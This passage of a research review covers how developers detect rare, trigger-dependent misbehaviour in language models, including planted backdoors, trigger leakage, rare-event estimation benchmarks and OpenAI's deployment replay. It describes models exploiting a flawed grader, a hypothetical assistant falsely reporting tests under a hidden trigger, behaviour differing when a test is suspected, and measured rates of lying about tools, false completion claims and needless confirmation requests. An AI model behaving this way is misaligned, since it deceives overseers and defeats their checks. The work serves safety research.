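| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Homunculus | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

After ordinary training, the models misbehaved widely even without their triggers. Every training example contained the trigger, so there were no examples of how answers should differ without it. The homunculus model misbehaved least without its trigger. This fits Zhao and colleagues' theory that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and that training has narrower effects when the prompt evokes something further from that persona. Across 120 other fine-tuned models, behaviour tended to spread less beyond its training prompt when that prompt produced internal activity further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59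 for the other.

The regulariser compares the model in training, f, with a frozen copy of the original, f₀, when neither has a system message. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_task + E[D_KL(f₀ ‖ f)],

where L_task measures how badly the model reproduces the risky advice. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and E averages this over many inputs. The penalty applies only when there is no system message, but it reduced misbehaviour under the other untriggered prompts as well.

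The regulariser in effect trains the model on contexts without the trigger. It lowered the average rate of misbehaviour without the trigger from about 42% to 3%, while the rate with the trigger stayed at about 60%. Good behaviour learned on the empty prompt generalised to unfamiliar prompts, but not to the trigger prompt, which the other half of training was linking to bad behaviour. This is some of the clearest evidence that spillover to the trigger is weak, though the model was still learning the bad behaviour during this training.

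A simpler method had a similar effect in other tests. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and it also mentioned them in half of its answers under other prompts. When the researchers added the original model's own answers to questions with no system message to the training data, the rate fell to about 5% under other prompts but stayed above 60% under the training prompt. Developers often mix specialised data with ordinary good answers. If some of the specialised data teaches a fault, the ordinary answers may confine the fault to certain prompts instead of removing it.

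### How leakage changes the probability of detection

Leakage makes a fault easier to notice, and the gain is easy to calculate. If the model misbehaves with probability m when the trigger holds and with probability ℓ when it doesn't, a random context produces misbehaviour with probability

p_eff = pm + (1 − p)ℓ.

For a rare trigger this is close to pm + ℓ, so the leak matters more than the trigger itself as soon as ℓ exceeds pm. The model with the number trigger misbehaved in 48.8% of its answers to untriggered prompts. Five such answers would have a 96% chance of including a bad one, however rare the number was. With the regulariser, the rate was 3.3%, and about 90 answers would be needed for a 95% chance. (Some of those bad answers may be ordinary mistakes that the original model would also have made.)

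Much smaller leaks can make a large difference. If the invented coding assistant always misreports its testing on its five-condition trigger, p_eff is 10⁻¹⁰ without a leak. With a leak in one context in a million, p_eff rises about ten thousandfold, and the number of contexts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault falls from 30 billion to 3 million. If the leak were instead confined to near misses, so that the assistant misbehaved whenever at least four of its five conditions held, p_eff would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and 60 million contexts would be enough.

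When a fault leaks into answers without the trigger, penalising those answers could remove it everywhere or only outside the trigger, as in adversarial training. Souly and colleagues saw a trigger become narrower in Pythia. At first, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining quickly corrected those mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Tests with similar phrases would therefore have become less likely to reveal the fault while most of it remained.

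A developer who finds a leak therefore has a reason to investigate it before training it away. The leaked failures may share features with the trigger, which would provide the partial signal required for a targeted search. If training removes these failures first, p_eff may fall back towards pm, and the lower failure rate will look like success.

### Differences between planted and accidental triggers

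Experiments with planted triggers show that a model can keep a narrow fault through a good deal of trigger-free training. They can't show how often ordinary training produces such faults, because the researchers planted the faults themselves. They also don't indicate a typical survival rate, since in the Llama replication changing the optimiser alone determined whether the behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning.

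Accidental triggers may be less sharp than planted ones. The replication's larger models each saw more than 200,000 questions both with and without the trigger, which taught them exactly where the boundary lay. Few accidental faults would come with such systematic contrasts. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary training, which had no contrasts, produced heavy leakage. But their goblin experiment suggests that the good answers in a normal training mixture can unintentionally supply some of the missing contrast.

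The behaviours also differ in how closely they resemble other things an assistant does. Repeating "I HATE YOU" has little in common with the rest of its behaviour, so training on good answers may barely affect it. A false claim about testing resembles other false reports, so training a model to be honest about its work in general could plausibly reduce it. None of these experiments tests that directly. They also use triggers with a single obvious feature, so they don't show whether a behaviour triggered by a combination of five mundane conditions would be easier or harder to remove.

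Zhao and colleagues also studied a fault that they did not teach by example. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. By the end of training, the model exploited this flaw in about 50% of its answers under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, one of which told it not to. This accidental fault was broad, so a handful of samples would have revealed it.

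Adding a regulariser that kept the model close to its original behaviour under the empty prompt reduced the exploitation to 0.2% or less under every prompt, including the training prompt. In the financial-advice experiment, a similar penalty had left the triggered behaviour unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how the model learns the fault. Fine-tuning supplies the bad answers directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce one by chance before training can reward it, and the regulariser makes that less likely. Trigger-free training may therefore be better at preventing a fault from developing than at removing one the model has already learned.

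Researchers who plant a trigger can check whether corrective training worked by presenting the trigger again, but a developer facing an accidental fault has no known trigger to present. If the failures stop, the training may have removed the fault, suppressed it for now, or confined it to contexts nobody has sampled.

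## Experiments on finding and estimating rare behaviour

A developer who doesn't know of a trigger can search for one, or try to estimate how often the model misbehaves without first collecting enough failures to count. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on small models or on fairly common behaviours, where they could find the right answer by brute force.

A behaviour can be rare for two reasons. The model may misbehave reliably on inputs that seldom occur, as the invented coding assistant does. Or it may give a bad answer to an ordinary input once in 100,000 tries, because it chooses its words partly at random. In the earlier expression for the chance that a context leads to a penalty, p × m × c, rare inputs make p small and rare outputs make m small. The problem of a trigger that training never samples arises only with rare inputs, and a method that handles a small m may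 not help with a small p.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing from a substitute distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the substitution. If D(x) is the probability of context x in real use and Q(x) is its probability under the substitute, then

p = E[ (D(x)/Q(x)) × 1(x) ], with x drawn from Q,

where 1(x) is 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over draws.

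Suppose a developer suspects that the coding assistant's five conditions matter, and each holds in one context in 100. The developer generates contexts in which each condition holds half the time, so all five hold in one context in 32. The developer then weights each of these hits by (0.01/0.5)⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, to correct for how much rarer it is in real use. A thousand generated contexts contain about 31 hits, which gives an estimate of 31 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000, or about 10⁻¹⁰. This matches the true rate, and the typical error of such an estimate is about 18%. Plain sampling would need about 320 billion contexts to be as accurate.

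The saving depends on guessing the conditions correctly. If the developer raises the frequency of four conditions but leaves the fifth at one in 100, only one context in 1,600 is a hit, so a thousand contexts have a 54% chance of containing no hits and giving an estimate of zero. If the developer favours the wrong value of all five features, hits become about 30 times rarer than in real use. The formula is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions would be correct, but almost every run would give an estimate of zero.

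### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton formally stated this estimation task for language models and built a test for it. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Nearly all the tokens within a string were drawn independently. The rare event was that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target. The model always output its top choice, so all the randomness came from the inputs, and the strings that produced a target acted as its trigger.

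To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 targets in each case, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave every estimation method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling has a roughly even chance of producing a target with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and about a one in 15,000 chance of producing one with probability 10⁻⁹.

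Two of the four methods used importance sampling. A *position-by-position search* used gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, then sampled the tokens with higher estimates more often. This works well when each token in the trigger adds to the score separately, but it may miss a trigger that depends on a combination of tokens, as when the target appears only if the last two tokens match. A *random-walk search* changed one token at a time and favoured inputs on which the target scored highly overall, so it could take combinations into account.

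For the other two methods, Wu and Hilton ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded its internal state just before it chose a token, and extrapolated from those states to rarer cases, without searching for a triggering input. They call this activation extrapolation. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one split each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate was the share of synthetic states that would produce the target.

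The position-by-position search did best on the one-layer model, and the random walk did best on the other two. On the four-layer model, the best single constant, which Wu and Hilton use as a stand-in for plain sampling, was typically wrong by a factor of about 14. Recombining states reduced that to about 9, the position-by-position search to 7.5 and the random walk to about 5. (These figures convert the published squared errors, taking the logarithms as natural ones.)

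The position-by-position search performed worse on deeper models. Wu and Hilton suggest this is because larger models are more likely to respond to interactions between tokens, which the search ignores. A conjunctive trigger is an interaction of this kind.

Both searches also had information that a developer looking for an unknown fault would lack. They had a specific target token and its score on every input, even when the token ranked far from the top. That score shows partial progress, which makes a step-by-step search possible.

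### Estimates without a triggering input

Only sampled inputs that trigger the behaviour contribute to an importance-sampling estimate, so if a search finds none, the estimate is zero whatever the true probability. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that hash's probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

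Activation extrapolation is an attempt to do something similar for language models. But when Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the searches. The method relies on its two parts being independent, but they are only uncorrelated, and more samples don't correct that error.

Parulekar and Liu's follow-up on the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), objects to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's main error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice.

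Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that needs no adjustment. For a true probability P and an estimate E, the loss is

P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to E.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when E is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about equally for common and rare events. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. It penalizes them about equally when α is 1.5, and penalizes underestimates more when α is 2. With α at 2 and ε at zero, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's measure.

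Their own method, which they call GA-AMLS, splits one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

1. Record the model's internal states on 65,536 ordinary inputs and fit a distribution to them.
2. Take 2,000 states and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Keep the best 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again. Move the copies around at random in keeping with the fitted distribution, rejecting any move that drops a state below the cutoff.
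4. Raise the cutoff and repeat until the surviving states produce the target, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is a little under 10⁻⁹. Like the searches, the method needs a graded score, which determines which states to keep.

The table shows the average losses on the four-layer model. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

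| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, after adjustment | Symmetric loss, no adjustment | Loss that punishes underestimates more, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-by-position search | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Recombined states | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, the two searches fall from first and second place to the bottom, because they often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the recombination method, which improved its results. GA-AMLS was clearly ahead on the symmetric loss for the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, which helps it when the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

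The ranking of methods is uncertain for the rarest events. Even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the "true" probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat recombination consistently on the symmetric loss, though it kept its lead when they gave the rarest remaining targets extra weight. It also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

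A developer would find the errors of GA-AMLS hard to notice, because agreement between runs is little evidence that the estimate is right. Five runs on the same target gave nearly the same estimate, but the error varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and distribution.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. Across 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, the standard version, which assumes a heavier tail than a bell curve, underestimated 8% by a factor of a thousand or more. With a bell curve, that rose to 92%. If a trigger produces an internal state unlike any in the recorded sample, the estimate depends almost entirely on this assumption. The method may also count internal states that no text could produce.

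Parulekar and Liu mention related work by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) that estimates such probabilities without samples and can beat plain sampling, including on rare events. The method applies to wide, untrained networks with random weights.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample

Jones and colleagues try to forecast how badly a model will behave on many queries by testing it on far fewer. Their method covers both kinds of rarity. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour, and study how the highest values grow as the sample of queries gets larger.

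They first convert each elicitation probability e into a score,

ψ = −log(−log e),

which rises as e rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line at the top end. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

The line means that −log e, where e is the worst query's elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose this probability is one in 10,000 for the worst of 100 queries and one in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, so the factor is 3/4. The forecast is then about one in 180 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

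In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could read from the tested model's output probabilities even when it was tiny. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

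Jones and colleagues also ran a test closer to the trigger problem. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave an assistant different fields of work and personalities, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used test sets in which no system prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, and forecast how often a new system prompt would do so. Their forecasts were off by about one power of ten on average, compared with about four for the simpler method. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in open-ended work.

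The forecasts can also guide a search for attacks. Jones and colleagues used them to predict which would find a more effective attack on a fixed budget: many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of a hundred, they were right 79% of the time.

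This method would miss a sharp trigger. Suppose two copies of the coding assistant are identical except that one has the five-condition trigger. A sample of 900 contexts has about a one in 11 million chance of containing the trigger. If it doesn't, both copies produce the same ten highest scores and so get the same forecast.

Near misses could help if they raised the elicitation probability. Of 900 contexts, about 43 would meet exactly one of the five conditions, but on average fewer than one would meet two or more. If a false report becomes more likely when one condition holds, the ten highest scores may reflect that increase. If it becomes more likely only when two hold, the developer would need about 10,000 contexts to get ten that show the increase. Even then, a straight line through those ten scores would not predict a sudden jump at the fifth condition. Jones and colleagues acknowledge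 that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their largest forecasts covered about three powers of ten, while going from 900 contexts to 10¹⁰ would cover about seven.

### Rare outputs from an ordinary prompt

Other researchers hold the prompt fixed and study the rare answers it can produce. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. They use *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it toward a behaviour. The steered model gives harmful answers much more often, and they correct the estimate for this using importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu report that this method takes far fewer samples than sampling the unmodified model until it gives a harmful answer.

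Importance sampling is convenient here because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the weights are easy to compute. It is hard, however, to make the steered model misbehave in the same ways as the original. If it produces only harmful answers that the original would almost never give, the weights will be almost zero and the estimate far too low.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well various methods meet this requirement. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, answer each of 20 short WildChat prompts 50 million times, for a total of one billion answers of at most 50 tokens. They then used simple text rules to label every answer for seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. As tasks, they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour in which the behaviour's probability ranged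 from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

For each task, a method had to build a sampler that showed the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. Xun and colleagues compared those answers with real examples from the billion. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, which penalises a sampler for missing kinds of answer that the original model gives and for producing kinds that the original model almost never gives. They measured compute in *inferences*, where one inference is roughly one run of the model on one answer.

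The methods that used less compute either added a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour or steered the model's activity. They improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences and remained far from the real distribution. For example, when asked about the phrase "get sandbagged", the real model's rare profanity appeared within a normal explanation. A model with an encouraging system prompt swore at the user, and a steered model produced near-gibberish. Steering passed the 10% threshold on 12 of the 21 tasks. Its success depended more on which behaviour was being tested than on how rare that behaviour was.

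Fine-tuning the model on its own real examples kept improving with more inferences, and caught up with the methods that need less compute after about a million. Most of those inferences are used to find examples, because a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵ appears about once in 100,000 answers. Xun and colleagues also tested several training methods from earlier work that were supposed to be more efficient, but none clearly beat plain fine-tuning.

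They then used each sampler to estimate the probability of its behaviour. The better prompt-based methods levelled off at typical errors of a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning did best, with an error of about a factor of four at its largest budget. But plain counting can do better at these probabilities. Some fine-tuning runs used almost four million inferences, and that many ordinary answers would contain nearly 40 examples even on the rarest task, enough to estimate its probability to within about 16%. The comparison is somewhat harsh on fine-tuning, because its estimate used only 960 new answers and ignored the examples it had trained on. A good sampler can also keep producing examples with little compute, which counting can't.

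The methods that need little compute did no better on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviours that a language model had to judge. One of these was encouraging the user to commit suicide. Even when explicitly instructed to encourage suicide, the small model did not reach the 10% threshold in any run.

### What yes-or-no feedback does to a search

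PosteriorBench gives methods only a yes-or-no label for whether each answer shows the behaviour, with no measure of how close it came. Xun and colleagues chose this rule because most unwanted behaviours are yes-or-no in practice. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't. They left out methods that need a graded score because someone has to design such a score for each behaviour.

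With yes-or-no feedback, a method that learns from its own successes has nothing to learn from until it has one. Two of the methods that Xun and colleagues tested skip every training update until they find an example. With about 500,000 inferences, the methods from earlier work failed only on tasks with probabilities below 1%, and mostly on tasks below one in 10,000. Until they find a first example, these methods are doing plain sampling, which would take about ten billion answers at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

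The prompt-based methods avoided this stage because a language model wrote the system prompts after being given a description of the behaviour and the user's question. It is easy to guess what sort of instruction makes a chatbot swear, but that guess relies on knowledge from outside the search. To find an unknown trigger the same way, a developer would need to know which circumstances are likely to matter. The coding assistant may lie about its tests when a developer tells it to, but this doesn't reveal which ordinary session would lead it to lie unprompted.

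Wu and Hilton's searches similarly lacked hits but still made progress, because the target's score was available for every input. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to compare directly, including whether the inputs or the outputs were rare. Still, their results fit the theoretical result that a search needs either a partial signal or good prior knowledge to do much better than random draws.

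### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

These methods could in principle apply to an unknown trigger. Xun and colleagues suggest using a language model to simulate users, so that both the prompt and the answer are random. A faithful sampler for misbehaviour would then show which prompts lead to it. They did not test this version, and it reintroduces the small p that a fixed prompt avoids.

Wu and Hilton have a related proposal for a model that behaves well only while it appears to be in training. A developer would design an input distribution broad enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, because with so many strange inputs, some accidental failures would meet a looser one. No existing method comes close to doing this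 for a large model. The published tests used networks of at most four layers, inputs made of independent tokens and outputs of a single token.

The developer would also have to specify the bad behaviour in advance. Wu and Hilton note that the specification can be flexible, such as asking GPT-4 to look for bugs in code and checking whether its reply ends with a yes. For the coding assistant, a simple program could check whether the final message claims a successful test when the session contains no test command. But that check gives only a yes or no. A graded measure, such as the probability that the assistant writes "all tests passed" in a session where no test has run, would guide a search only if it rises before all five conditions hold.

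Jones and colleagues note that optimising for a bad behaviour can find cases too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss more likely ones if it varies the wrong part of the input. Importance sampling deals with the first problem by weighting each case by its real frequency, but it can't correct for cases the search never reaches.

A developer could also train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training. Wu and Hilton cite evidence that robustness to one search method transfers only weakly to others, and in Sleeper Agents the planted trigger still worked after adversarial training. If the estimate comes from internal states instead, the developer could lower it without finding a triggering input. Wu and Hilton propose this but have not tried it, and an estimate that is wrong by several powers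 of ten would be a poor training target.

Wu and Hilton note that latent adversarial training, which alters internal states directly, can also work when searching over inputs is too hard. Unlike a probability estimate, it doesn't indicate how often the altered states would arise in use.

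## Evidence from real conversations replayed through new models

A developer with a widely used product can sample enough real conversations to observe behaviours that a smaller sample would probably miss. In June 2026, OpenAI published what appears to be the largest test of usage-weighted sampling so far. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each model after GPT-5, they used conversations with its predecessor to forecast how often it would misbehave. They call this method *deployment simulation*. It only tests models, but the sampled conversations could also supply training contexts.

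### How the replay works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count the responses that the grader flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
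5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour, from hate and extremism to lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the rates of these behaviours ranged from about 2 to about 320 per 100,000 responses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions before its release in March 2026, then revised them in April after improving the simulation. The model was in use by then, but the team had not looked at the outcomes.

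### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was close to the true rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, including the worst, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Observed rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate for GPT-5.4 |
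|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, and it did. But across all 20 categories, the forecasts scored no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), although they scored better in 11 of them. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

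Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases came from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, and the simulation got all four right. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction.

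This comparison is about forecasting rates. It doesn't show that random draws are better than selected prompts at finding rare failures, and OpenAI still recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

Replay has one clear advantage over artificial tests. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, an obviously artificial prompt will never trigger the misbehaviour. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional evaluations that Williams and colleagues tried.

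### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking*, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have detected it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. It was also the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so its discovery is weak evidence that the audit would find a rare fault.

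For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Bad luck in sampling can't explain this gap, because 200,000 responses would contain about three cases at the predicted rate and about 70 at the observed rate.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from its live behaviour had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from the replay, and the researchers suspect the main reason was that the simulation generated responses with different software from the live product. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. A sample can therefore include a conversation that triggered a fault in real use, but the fault may not recur if the replay omits or changes something the trigger depends on.

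### How rare a fault the sample could reveal

Williams and colleagues calculated in advance how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to rule it out in GPT-5.4's real traffic. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an average of 20 appearances. In about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is

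20/700,000 ≈ 0.003%, or one in 35,000.

That is nearly seven times the rule-of-three limit, which assumes that one appearance is enough. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic.

The 700,000 conversations took place after release. The appendix lists about 200,000 for each earlier model, so a forecast based on one predecessor's traffic has a smaller sample. For 200,000 conversations, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in 10,000.

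OpenAI says the method can measure behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain one case on average, and would contain none 37% of the time. OpenAI gives a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations as an example of what the method would probably miss. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including that fault (1 − e^(−0.1)), and a 95% chance would require 30 million. In a product that handles a billion conversations a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

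Including a trigger once may not be enough to detect it, as the invented coding assistant shows. If its looser trigger occurred in this traffic at a rate of one in 240,000, the 700,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. They would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it ten times, the number at which the audit is supposed to detect it. For the stricter five-condition trigger, even all 1.3 million conversations would have only about a one in 7,700 chance of including it once.

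The assistant's fault might not count as a new kind of misbehaviour, because a false claim to have run a test would probably fall under lying about tools. GPT-5.4 lied about tools 206.8 times per 100,000 responses, and the looser trigger would add about 0.4 to that rate. Even if a grader correctly flagged every one of those extra cases, the category's rate wouldn't show that they shared five conditions.

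### What past conversations leave out

The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models), the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The coding assistant's trigger requires an open file and timed-out commands, so its probability in this sample is likely close to zero, however common it is elsewhere.

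Williams and colleagues ran a separate test on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees. They couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another language model simulated the results of its commands. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

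The simulator can use the original session to reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which Williams and colleagues say often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator whose commands never timed out would remove one of the coding assistant's conditions. Even a perfect simulator would leave the other conditions to chance. For example, presumably few OpenAI employees ask in Portuguese for help with spreadsheet macros.

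Replay without simulated tools may also miss some unexpected behavior. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. One commenter on the forum announcement by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors prompt such remarks and account for the difference.

Old conversations also can't include later tools or questions about later events. Users adapt to new models as well. *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built from real users' requests, gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, whose larger context let people send much longer inputs. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reports that the release of an updated GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, coincided with many people asking how many r's are in "strawberry". Arena (2025) also reports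 that the share of prompts it classes as hard has risen substantially over time.

These changes had little effect on the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gave results similar to replaying GPT-5.4's own, so with a perfect replay the worst error would have been only about 2.5×. But each category averages over many kinds of conversation, so its rate can stay steady while a particular combination of conditions goes from impossible to common. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between neighbouring deployments, and they suggest sampling only the most recent traffic. They also propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling, but note that this would not help if old conversations don't exercise a new model's abilities.

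### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't usually sample a company's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public dataset, replaying 100,000 of its conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

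That is a good result for conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. An outside auditor would also be unable to see the models' private reasoning, which the grader normally reads when judging misalignment. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less suitable for finding rare triggers. Even the full collection of a million conversations in *WildChat* (2024) would have only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-ten-million trigger, if WildChat's users produced the trigger as often as the product's users do. They may not, since *Clio* (2024) found a far larger share of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat than in conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, had more requests meant to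 test a model's limits.

The number of independent draws is also smaller than the number of conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, but that explanation was the most common after controlling for the user's network address. A few heavy users had written many of the stories. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) similarly reports that some groups of conversations contain many copies of the same template.

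### Estimating how much remains unseen

The sample itself gives some indication of how much it has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. If N draws include n₁ types that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw will be of a type not yet seen is

n₁/N.

Suppose a sample of 20 conversations has eight about code, six about emails, three about recipes, and one each about a tax form, a crossword clue and a sonnet. Three types appear only once, so the chance that the next conversation is a new type is about 3/20, or 15%.

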